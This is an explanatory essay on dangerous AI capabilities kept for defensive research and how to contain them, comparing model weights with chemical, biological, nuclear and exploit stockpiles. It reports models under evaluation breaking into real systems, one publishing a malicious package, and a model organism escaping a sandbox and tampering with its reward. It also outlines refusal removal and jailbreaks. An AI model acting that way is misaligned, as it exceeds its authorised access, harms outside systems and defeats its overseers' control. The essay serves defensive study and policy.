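# Dangerous capabilities kept for defensive AI research, and how they are contained

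## What defensive AI research keeps, and why

Defensive AI research studies how AI systems could contribute to severe harm, such as an attack on critical computer systems or the making of a biological weapon, in order to put protections in place first. A team cannot measure how much a model would help an attacker if the model refuses every question an attacker would ask, and it cannot tell whether a protection holds without trying to break it. So AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), create or use dangerous models, datasets and techniques that they keep from the general public.

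### Weights, safeguards and dangerous capability

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

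Developers use two kinds of safeguards to stop misuse of a released model. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests. Classifiers (separate models that read requests and answers and block some of them), monitoring, and account controls run outside the model on the developer's servers. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the server-side safeguards and train away its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained away the refusals of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release. They used further reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on a general science test.

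A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. How dangerous it is depends on who is using the model, because a state laboratory already has most of what it needs to cause harm, while a novice has little. AI can supply some of what is missing, but not all of it. A model may explain uranium enrichment, for instance, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. Evaluators therefore want to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Many of these capabilities are also dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful ends. For example, the skill of finding a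 security hole in software is useful both for patching it and for breaking in.

### What a programme holds

Defensive AI research keeps helpful-only models, which are versions of models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Researchers use them to find out what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Testing the ordinary version can't reveal this, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Developers often have to build the helpful-only version deliberately. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that training may mix refusal in with everything else, leaving no earlier version without refusals.

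In a safeguards-off test, by contrast, the testers switch off the deployed classifiers and monitoring but leave the model itself unchanged, so it may still have its refusal training. Such a test shows how far a model gets in a long task when no outside filter cuts the attempt short. AISI tests this way because, according to its *Incident Report*, it wants to measure a model's maximum capability under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

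News accounts often fail to distinguish between changing how a model responds and removing the safeguards around it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* called them "guardrail-free versions". OpenAI (2026) said more specifically that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", which does not mean that all such refusals were removed, and that it ran the test without its production classifiers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, and were not helpful-only versions.

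When a helpful-only model attacks a real system, the missing training is an obvious possible cause. Anthropic's models had that training and still attacked real systems, although Anthropic had also wrongly told them that they had no internet access. A safeguards-off test can also understate the ability of a model with that training, because the model may still refuse some tasks. The size of this effect varies by subject. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI, for their cybersecurity comparison because it refused only 0.7% of the time. For biology, they used a helpful-only o3.

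A determined attacker might do more than remove a model's refusals, so some programmes also fine-tune a model (train it further on selected material) to find the worst that a skilled, well-funded group could make it do once it had the weights. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss with OpenAI's best training methods. They assumed an adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In biology, scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. In cybersecurity, scores hardly changed, because the released model had never refused those tests and failed mostly through a lack of general competence, such as managing time badly or giving up early. Overall, the fine-tuned model performed below o3, and OpenAI counted this among its reasons for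 releasing gpt-oss. Developers need to run such tests before release because they can do little about an open-weight model once it is out.

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a harmful trait so that researchers can study the trait. Researchers use it to investigate what causes bad behaviour, which is hard to do with a model that does not show the behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained one of its larger models on 80 tasks in which it could earn its reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several public models. This is decent evidence that rewarded cheating can be one cause of such behaviour. It is weaker evidence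 of how often the behaviour would occur outside a simulation, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause.

Defensive researchers also keep hazardous datasets, which contain questions, answers and documents about dangerous subjects. Evaluators use them to measure how much dangerous knowledge a model has and whether an attempt to keep that knowledge out has worked. For example, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. To see whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. They trained away both models' refusals and tested them on hazardous biology questions. The scores showed no sign of a substantial effect. Such datasets can also be information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. Wallace and colleagues note that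 assembling some of theirs probably took more expertise than a novice has, which suggests that a finished dataset could spare a novice some of the work.

Researchers also keep working attack methods to test safeguards. The best known is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Refusing a plain request is an easy test, and only an attack shows whether a safeguard holds against someone trying to get past it. A safeguard that withstands current attacks may still fail against later ones. Evaluators also need attacks to compare models fairly. Wallace and colleagues, for example, used jailbreaks to get answers from competing models that would otherwise have scored nothing.

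Finally, developers keep some strong models for defenders to use. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Those partners need to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them, and a classifier that blocks attack code will also block a defender who needs that code to prove that a flaw is real. Even so, Mythos is not a helpful-only model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with dual-use security work.

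Some evidence suggests that defenders gain from AI of this kind. CSIS cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. CSIS also describes how Hugging Face, after the July break-in, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. But according to OpenAI, Hugging Face began that reconstruction with open-source models, so some defensive tasks may not need a model withheld from the public.

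### Refusing is different from being unable

Several of these items exist because of the argument that developers should test a model both before and after they apply safeguards, and report both results. The clearest example is gpt-oss, which was tested on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20% on these questions. The released model scored about 0% because it refused every time, but after the fine-tuning described above, it scored higher than the experts. A reader who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer. The higher score also needs careful interpretation, because answering written questions is different from doing laboratory work, and the fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

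Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, set out what each combination of results would mean for a developer.

| Ability without safeguards | Behaviour with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Release is probably safe, even with open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | Release may still be safe, but refusals need work before a stronger model arrives |
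| Dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Restricted access through the developer's servers may be safe; the weights need protection |
| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

The researchers tried the scheme on four models from 2024. To measure ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a public dataset that tests for hazardous knowledge. These questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. To test safeguards, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on knowledge, at 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. A capability test alone would have missed this difference. The demonstration is small, and the ability scores are a minimum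 because the researchers had no helpful-only versions of the models. The verdicts also depend on the accuracy cut-off. At 60%, GPT-4o looks unfit for release, whereas at 80% all four models might pass.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the main developers in early 2025, few reported test results from both before and after safety measures were applied to their models. The practice has since spread at least somewhat. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained version refused to try.

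Bowen and colleagues argue that tests should inform planning for later models and for the day a safeguard fails, as well as show whether the current model is safe. They are answering people who think a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, either that the model cannot do the harm or that it reliably refuses to. That view seems to me too broad, especially when the argument rests on refusal. A convincing demonstration that a model lacks an ability goes a long way towards settling whether to release it, but a demonstration that it refuses settles much less, given that gpt-oss lost its refusals in one extra stage of training.

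It is hard to show that a model can't do something, because better prompts, tools or training data might always draw out more capability. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among the limits of their attempt. Even a worst-case score is therefore an estimate, and a cleverer attacker might exceed it. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer that builds a helpful-only model just to test it has created something new to guard, but they think strict security and restricted access can deal with this.

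### Four ways a held capability causes harm

Theft is the most familiar danger. An outsider who stole the weights of a helpful-only model would not need to remove refusals or evade classifiers. Bowen and colleagues consider this risk especially serious for organisations that keep such weights for research.

Someone with access can misuse a model without breaking in. Evaluation staff use helpful-only models in their work, and Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious insider could direct an unrestricted model to carry out a large cyberattack. Outside partners with special access could do the same.

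Well-meaning researchers can cause harm by publishing their work. They may publish an attack on an open-weight model and then find that it also works on closed models that millions of people use. With this sort of problem in mind, Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuning only in outline and withheld the resulting weights.

The last danger is the model's own actions during a test. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which a model under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was trying to solve a security exercise and published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Nobody had stolen the model or asked it to attack those systems. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked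 this behaviour, but it had switched them off to measure what the model could do.

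## How model weights differ from weapons stockpiles

Governments kept dangerous material for defensive research long before language models existed. A team testing an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax bacteria, and a team testing gas masks needs nerve agent. Arms-control treaties ban weapons but let states hold small amounts of the same material for protection. These treaties are only a partial precedent for rules about dangerous AI models, because many of the treaty rules rely on limiting and guarding a physical quantity, while model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy.

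### What the treaties let defensive programmes keep

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states. Under Article I, each agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease-preventing, protective or other peaceful purposes.

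Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list banned germs or set a limit in grams. The same vial of anthrax bacteria is lawful in a vaccine programme but not in a weapons programme, so its legality depends on whether the holder can justify having it. This wording covers agents that nobody had heard of in 1972, but the convention has no inspectors to test a state's justification. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

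Even a sincere defensive purpose may not settle whether a project is lawful. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, with no live germs in it, to learn how well the design worked. US officials regarded this as defensive research. Critics replied that the second paragraph of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons and means of delivery designed for hostile use, and makes no exception for protective purposes. A defender of the project could answer that a bomblet built for a test isn't designed for hostile use. The dispute is over whether a state may build a threat in order to measure it. OpenAI's researchers faced a similar choice when they fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

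The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, restricts the amounts of certain chemicals a state may hold as well as the purposes, and inspectors check compliance. Its strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that have been used as weapons or closely resemble ones that have, and that have few peaceful uses. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and amounts it can justify for those purposes. Its total holding may never exceed one tonne, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in any year. That is enough to test masks and antidotes but too little for a military arsenal, given that member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons for destruction.

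The rules also limit the equipment. A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits largely by measuring the vessels and examining how the lines are set up. Small vessels that stop between batches can't produce agent nearly as fast as a weapons plant, so inspectors don't have to rely entirely on the state's account of what it made.

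One further facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others may make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year are exempt from declarations and inspections, unless their work is protective. Although the treaty permits defence, it therefore puts a small defensive laboratory under closer watch than a small medical one. This makes sense because defensive work resembles weapons work more closely than medicine does.

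A state planning a new facility must describe it to the treaty's secretariat at least 180 days before operations begin. For the single small-scale facility, the description must include an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. Each year the state must report what the facility made, used, stored and shipped, and what it expects to make the following year. Inspectors visit and may leave monitoring instruments on site. If one state wants to send a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state.

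A government could apply many of these rules to AI. It could limit helpful-only models to stated purposes, require developers to declare where they keep them, and forbid recipients to pass the weights on. But a limit on copies, the equivalent of the one-tonne ceiling, would not be useful. A second tonne of nerve agent adds to the harm a stockpile can do, but a thief needs only one copy of a model to make more. Inspectors would also learn less. If some of a declared stock of sarin is missing, they know that something has gone wrong, but they cannot tell from finding a declared copy of a model in its proper place whether someone has made another.

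### Why the smallpox stocks still exist

Few dangerous holdings have been argued over for longer than the last known samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that vaccination had eradicated the disease. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), governments gathered all known stocks at two centres in the mid-1980s. Today these are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk in Russia. A WHO committee recommended in 1986 that the centres destroy the live virus.

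Another WHO committee set a deadline of 31 December 1993. Scientists raised research and public health concerns, and the date passed. The committee then proposed 30 June 1995, but WHO's Executive Board postponed discussing it. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, recommended destruction on 30 June 1999, subject to a further decision nearer the time.

When WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, 74 of the 79 that replied wanted the virus stocks destroyed, one opposed destruction and four were undecided. The nine experts on the WHO committee that met in January 1999 were more divided. Five wanted the virus destroyed by June, two wanted it destroyed eventually, with a review after five years, and two wanted to keep it. Those who wanted to keep it did not want to rule out discoveries that nobody could yet foresee. Their colleagues agreed that such discoveries might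 be useful but worried more about an escape. WHO staff had drafted a resolution to complete the destruction by the end of 1999, but the Assembly let the centres keep the virus temporarily for research.

The research took longer than planned. The World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised a "further, temporary, retention" of the virus stocks and put off setting a new destruction date until results allowed a consensus. In 2011 member states reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but still set no date. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that Iran led the opposition to a plan backed by the United States and Russia, and that the Assembly postponed the decision until 2014. According to *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, WHO's page on the body that now oversees the research, the Assembly endorsed continued retention in 2024 and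 plans another review for 2029 or sooner.

The need for live virus has changed over time, so deliberate delay does not explain all of this. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, reports that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. In 2018, the advisory committee considered each type of research separately. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that most members saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved. They were split over diagnostic tests. Most thought that drug developers still needed live virus, partly because only one approved drug existed and a second that worked differently would be a prudent addition.

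The concern about relying on one drug has some support. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) notes that the virus behind mpox, a related disease, had developed resistance to that drug, tecovirimat, in rare patients who needed long treatment. In 2024, member states also credited the research with benefits in the mpox emergencies, a use that had little to do with the original argument. The committee supports retention but not every experiment, and it wants researchers to keep their use of live virus for diagnostic tests to a minimum.

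Asher sets out the case against keeping the stocks. Scientists already have the full genome sequence and can continue much of the research from data, and manufacturers can make vaccine without the stocks. Since most people no longer receive the vaccine, an escape could be devastating. Those who want to keep the stocks reply that unknown samples may exist elsewhere, so the world needs to keep improving its defences.

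Laboratories may now be able to make the virus from scratch, which complicates the arguments on both sides. By 2016, WHO was saying this could be done with public information and common laboratory procedures. That year its advisory committee learned that scientists had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. If someone could rebuild smallpox, destroying the last vials would remove less of the danger than it would have in 1986. The case for keeping them would also be weaker, because researchers who later needed the virus might be able to rebuild it.

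WHO has tried to control this by allowing only the two centres to hold DNA that makes up more than 20% of the variola genome, and by forbidding anyone to try to make live virus from it. This is an ingenious way to apply a quantity limit to something close to information, but it limits physical DNA and not the published sequence.

The World Health Assembly tied destruction of the smallpox stocks to the completion of useful research, and researchers kept finding more useful research to do. A developer that promises to delete a helpful-only model "when the work is finished" may likewise find that temporary retention keeps being extended. Restricting the virus to two named centres has, however, allowed outsiders to examine both. WHO sends inspectors every two years. After they visited the CDC in April and May 2026, WHO reported that nothing needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to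 make further improvements.

### Five kinds of dangerous holding

The table compares model weights with four older kinds of holding. Its entries are generalisations, and those for pathogens in particular depend on the germ.

| | Nuclear material | Chemical agents | Pathogens | Software exploits | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it at almost no cost? | No | No, each batch needs ingredients and equipment | Partly, since living samples multiply but growing them takes skill | Yes | Yes |
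| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes, if the accounts are accurate | Yes, except for very small amounts | Often not | No | No |
| Does quantity matter? | Yes, a bomb takes kilograms | Yes | Less, because a thief can grow more | No | No for possession, yes for the number of copies running |
| Does use need scarce equipment? | Yes | Some | Some, depending on the germ | Rarely | Little for one copy, a great deal for use at scale |
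| Can outsiders witness destruction? | They can watch and measure its conversion to a less dangerous form | Yes | Yes, for samples they know about | Only for a particular copy | Only for a particular copy |

Nuclear material differs most sharply from model weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its inspections on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Stealing that much leaves the stockpile 8 kilograms short, and a thief who takes less can't copy it to make up the difference. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large plants that are hard to hide.

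Missing nuclear material doesn't always show up quickly in the accounts. In 2005 the operators of THORP, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed chamber for months. The fuel contained about 160 kilograms of plutonium, enough for many bombs. Nobody had stolen it, and discrepancies in the plant's accounts helped to reveal the leak. But the delay suggests how long a theft might go unnoticed in a plant that handles tonnes of material in liquid form. Nuclear accounting works because there is physical material to count, but it also requires accurate measurements and someone to act on them.

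An inventory can reveal theft from a weapons stockpile, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a defender has to notice the copying itself. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Sending that much data out of a data centre takes time, which gives security staff some chance to catch it.

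Destruction is also harder to verify for model weights than for physical stocks. In January 2014, South African scientists destroyed their stored fragments of variola DNA in front of WHO biosafety staff and other witnesses, using a certification procedure from 1994. The witnesses could be confident about what was in front of them and compare it with an inventory. Witnesses could also watch a developer erase model weights from a disk, but unless the developer had kept reliable records of every copy, they would have to take its word that no others existed. WHO could not rule out unknown vials of smallpox either, but someone must keep such a vial cold or dry for decades, while a forgotten backup needs no such care.

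### Where the contrast weakens

Pathogens are physical, but like digital weapons materials they are hard to track by quantity. Bacteria and viruses reproduce, so a researcher can take a trace from a flask, grow it elsewhere and leave the flask looking full. A record of how many millilitres a laboratory holds may therefore miss the theft of everything an attacker needs. This is presumably one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the one-tonne ceiling, since a gram of bacteria can grow into a tonne within a few weeks.

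Pathogens are still harder to copy than files. Growing a culture takes equipment and practice, samples can die or become contaminated, and turning a culture into an effective weapon is harder than growing it. Making an exact copy of a file takes no special skill. Biosecurity, which relies on vetted staff, restricted rooms and limits on who may receive samples, is probably a better model for AI programmes than nuclear accounting, but an AI programme would have to expect copies to be made faster and more cheaply after a failure.

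Controlling computing power is more promising. Weights can't be used without suitable chips, and the strongest models need many chips. Governments can count chips and data centres roughly as they count centrifuges. A criminal group that stole a very large model might be able to run a few copies, but not the thousands that a well-equipped company could run. This could considerably reduce harms that depend on scale, such as attacks on many organisations at once.

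A thief's limited access to computing power would do much less to prevent harms that need only one capable AI assistant than harms that need many. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and anyone with a credit card can rent such a chip by the hour. Larger models need several chips working together, but a server can hold them. Engineers also keep finding ways to run models on less hardware, so a thief who cannot run a stolen model today may be able to run it later. A state that steals weights may well have its own data centres, in which case hardware is hardly an obstacle. Computing power therefore limits how much a thief can do with a model more than whether the thief can use it at all.

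In some fields, such as biology, an attacker still faces physical obstacles after getting an answer from a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises the views of more than 50 experts who met in Washington in June 2025. Several warned that biosecurity rules are often based on the assumption that only a few well-resourced groups can do the most dangerous work, and that widely available AI may undermine this assumption. Others cautioned that biology still depends on hands-on skill and on experiments that vary from one laboratory to the next. The participants could not settle how much AI helps a would-be attacker, because testing lags behind the models.

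One of the report's policy options is stronger screening by companies that make DNA to order, which would check both customers and the sequences they request. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a defence at the "digital-physical boundary". Screening works whether the attacker used a stolen model, a public one or a textbook, but it protects only against attacks that have to cross that boundary. The output of a stolen model that is good at breaking into computers can do damage without being turned into anything physical, so the nearest thing to screening is the security of every possible target. A programme that holds a cyber model therefore has less outside protection to fall back on than one that holds a biology model. This is a reason to guard the cyber model's weights more tightly than we would if we compared only the severity of the worst outcomes.

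### Physical stocks fail too

Governments have not always kept their physical stocks safe. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

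Investigators had compared the spores in the letters with more than a thousand laboratory samples. Rare genetic variants in the letters pointed to RMR-1029, a flask of spores in Ivins's keeping. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, reviewed the science. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from that flask but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish their origin. The committee did not review the rest of the FBI's case or give a view on Ivins's guilt.

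The letters are therefore weaker evidence of an insider attack than many accounts suggest, but they better illustrate the limits of inventories. The committee also found that the spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask. If the flask was the source, someone must have taken a sample, grown a new batch and purified it, which could have left the flask almost as full as before. An inventory would have been of little use against this, as it would be against an authorised researcher who copies a set of weights.

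The smallpox vials show that a holder can also lose track of its own material. WHO had asked countries to give up or destroy their samples, and officials believed that the two approved centres held all that remained. Then in June 2014 staff at a US government laboratory in Maryland found 16 old vials that carried smallpox labels or looked suspicious. Six still contained live virus after decades in storage, and one of the strains was previously unknown. After testing, officials destroyed the vials in front of witnesses. The forbidden stock had remained on government premises without any theft or smuggling, because people left and the records did not follow the vials. Computer files are probably even easier to lose track of, since backup systems create copies without anyone deciding to keep them.

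In a third failure, Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation to laboratories developing ways to detect an attack. In May 2015 one of those laboratories reported that it could grow bacteria from a sample. Defence officials traced about a decade of shipments to nearly 200 laboratories, in every US state and several other countries. Officials reported no illnesses, although some people who might have been exposed took antibiotics as a precaution.

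Dugway used radiation to kill the spores, then tested samples for survivors. The doses did not reliably kill everything, and the test used too little of each sample to be likely to find a few survivors, so staff could follow the procedure correctly and still send out live anthrax. A developer could make a similar mistake by training a dangerous model to refuse and checking it with only a small number of requests before releasing it. The model can pass this check and still have the dangerous ability, as OpenAI showed when it trained away the refusals of gpt-oss. Dugway could at least call the recipients, who could destroy their samples, but a developer that had published the weights would have no list of who held them.

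Physical control probably limited some of these failures, though it prevented none of them. Officials could collect the smallpox vials once they found them, and the live anthrax stayed in laboratories whose staff knew how to handle bacteria. Digital holdings mostly lack this modest benefit.

### What happened when attack software leaked

Model weights have more in common with software exploits than with weapons stockpiles. Exploits are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The best-known exploit to leak is EternalBlue, which targeted a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it for more than five years to gather intelligence. This was not defensive research, so the case is weak evidence on whether defenders should keep such files, but better evidence of what happens when one leaks.

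In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. The NSA still had its own copy but could not recover the others. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had learned of the theft and warned the company, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's NHS hospital trusts. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

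Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that hackers it linked to China had been using versions of tools that the Shadow Brokers later published, at least a year before their publication. Symantec thought the hackers might have rebuilt the tools after seeing them used in an attack. Using an exploit means sending it to the target's computer, where the target may capture it. Model weights are less exposed because a developer can let people use a model without sending them the weights. Outsiders may still be able to train an imitation on the model's answers, though that takes more work than copying a file.

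Stolen weights can be harder to neutralize than a stolen exploit. EternalBlue stopped working on machines once people installed Microsoft's patch for Windows. No single patch could do this to a stolen model with general skill at finding flaws, because its holder could direct it at other software. The model would become less dangerous as defenders improved and similar models became freely available, but nobody could predict when.

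FireEye, a US security company, handled a theft better. Its red teams attacked clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and it kept a collection of tools for this work. In December 2020 it announced that hackers, who it believed were working for a state, had stolen some of the tools. It didn't know whether the thieves meant to use them or publish them, so it released more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that let security software recognise the tools, and listed the known flaws that its customers should repair first. At the time it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools.

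FireEye could respond this way partly because software makers already knew about every flaw its tools used, so repairs existed. It also knew exactly what it had lost, so it could describe each tool to the people who might face it. The NSA, by contrast, had kept a flaw secret from the company that could repair it, and its tool depended on that secrecy to be useful.

Countermeasures would be harder to write for a stolen model. Security software can recognise a program by features that stay the same from one copy to the next, but a model can write different code each time. A research programme can prepare by recording the flaws its model finds during tests, reporting them to the software makers, and making sure that patches are released before a thief can find the same flaws. The thief would still have the model's general ability, but not a ready supply of working attacks that the programme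 had already discovered.

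## Deciding whether to create or keep a dangerous capability

A stolen model is hard to neutralise, so a research team should think carefully before it builds a dangerous one, and again before it decides to keep it. AI developers have no shared procedure for this. Biologists have faced a similar decision for decades, because an experiment on a germ can help an attacker as well as a vaccine maker. Their experience, together with a few well-documented AI cases, suggests asking six questions in order:

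1. What defensive question will the work answer, and which decision depends on the answer?
2. Who might use the capability to cause harm, and what harm?
3. What is the marginal risk of creating or keeping it?
4. Could a safer substitute answer the same question?
5. Under what conditions may the work go ahead, and when must it stop?
6. Does someone outside the project approve?

The order of the questions matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. A team can't estimate marginal risk until it has named the attacker it fears and worked out what that attacker already has. It also can't judge a substitute until it knows what the substitute has to show. The answers can change as public models improve, so a team needs to ask the questions again about any capability it already holds.

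### The question and the feared harm

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, uses software called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might make good drugs. The software normally gives lower scores to molecules it predicts will be toxic. For an international security conference in 2021, the company's scientists considered how someone might misuse it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that when they reversed the scoring to favour predicted toxicity, the software in less than six hours generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, which the researchers recognised from public databases. The software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than these known weapons.

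Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not how toxic the new molecules were. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, introduce the results as thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as VX, which treats predicted toxicity as established. A toxicity model can be wrong, especially about molecules unlike the ones it was trained on, and a molecule's design does not include a method for making it.

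Some critics thought the alarm was misplaced. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is an argument about marginal risk. Someone who can make a nerve agent can choose a known one, so a list of untested alternatives may not help them much.

The experiment also shows why a team should write down its aim first, because two defensible aims can justify different amounts of danger. If the aim was to test whether someone could turn drug-discovery software towards poisons, the first recognisable nerve agent was enough. The thousands of further molecules added little evidence and created a list that an attacker might want. If the aim was to alarm an industry that had not thought about misuse, the large number helped. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence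 could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call".

The team used an existing system, MegaSyn, to generate the molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease. The dangerous capability was therefore already present in the company's ordinary work. Deleting the molecules would not remove it, and the researchers wrote that they could not delete the knowledge of how to generate them again.

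The second question, about who might cause what harm, is easy to answer too broadly. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on the long history of dual-use review in biology to suggest how to narrow the answer. They advise evaluators to ask what a model enables someone to do, such as making a virus spread more easily, instead of whether it knows about particular germs on a list. Biologists can now move parts of one organism into another, so a team that checks only the listed germs may miss a dangerous combination. Lists are still easy to follow and useful for controlling access to physical organisms.

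Pannu and colleagues would also start with the gravest harms, those from agents that could spread from person to person and cause a pandemic. A toxin can kill many people, but it doesn't spread by itself. They acknowledge that ordinary laboratory safety focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. They depart from that approach because evaluators can't test a model for every possible misuse.

The attackers of most concern also differ between fields. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A test of whether a model can teach a beginner would therefore be much more useful for assessing this biological risk than for assessing catastrophic cyber risk.

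### Estimating marginal risk

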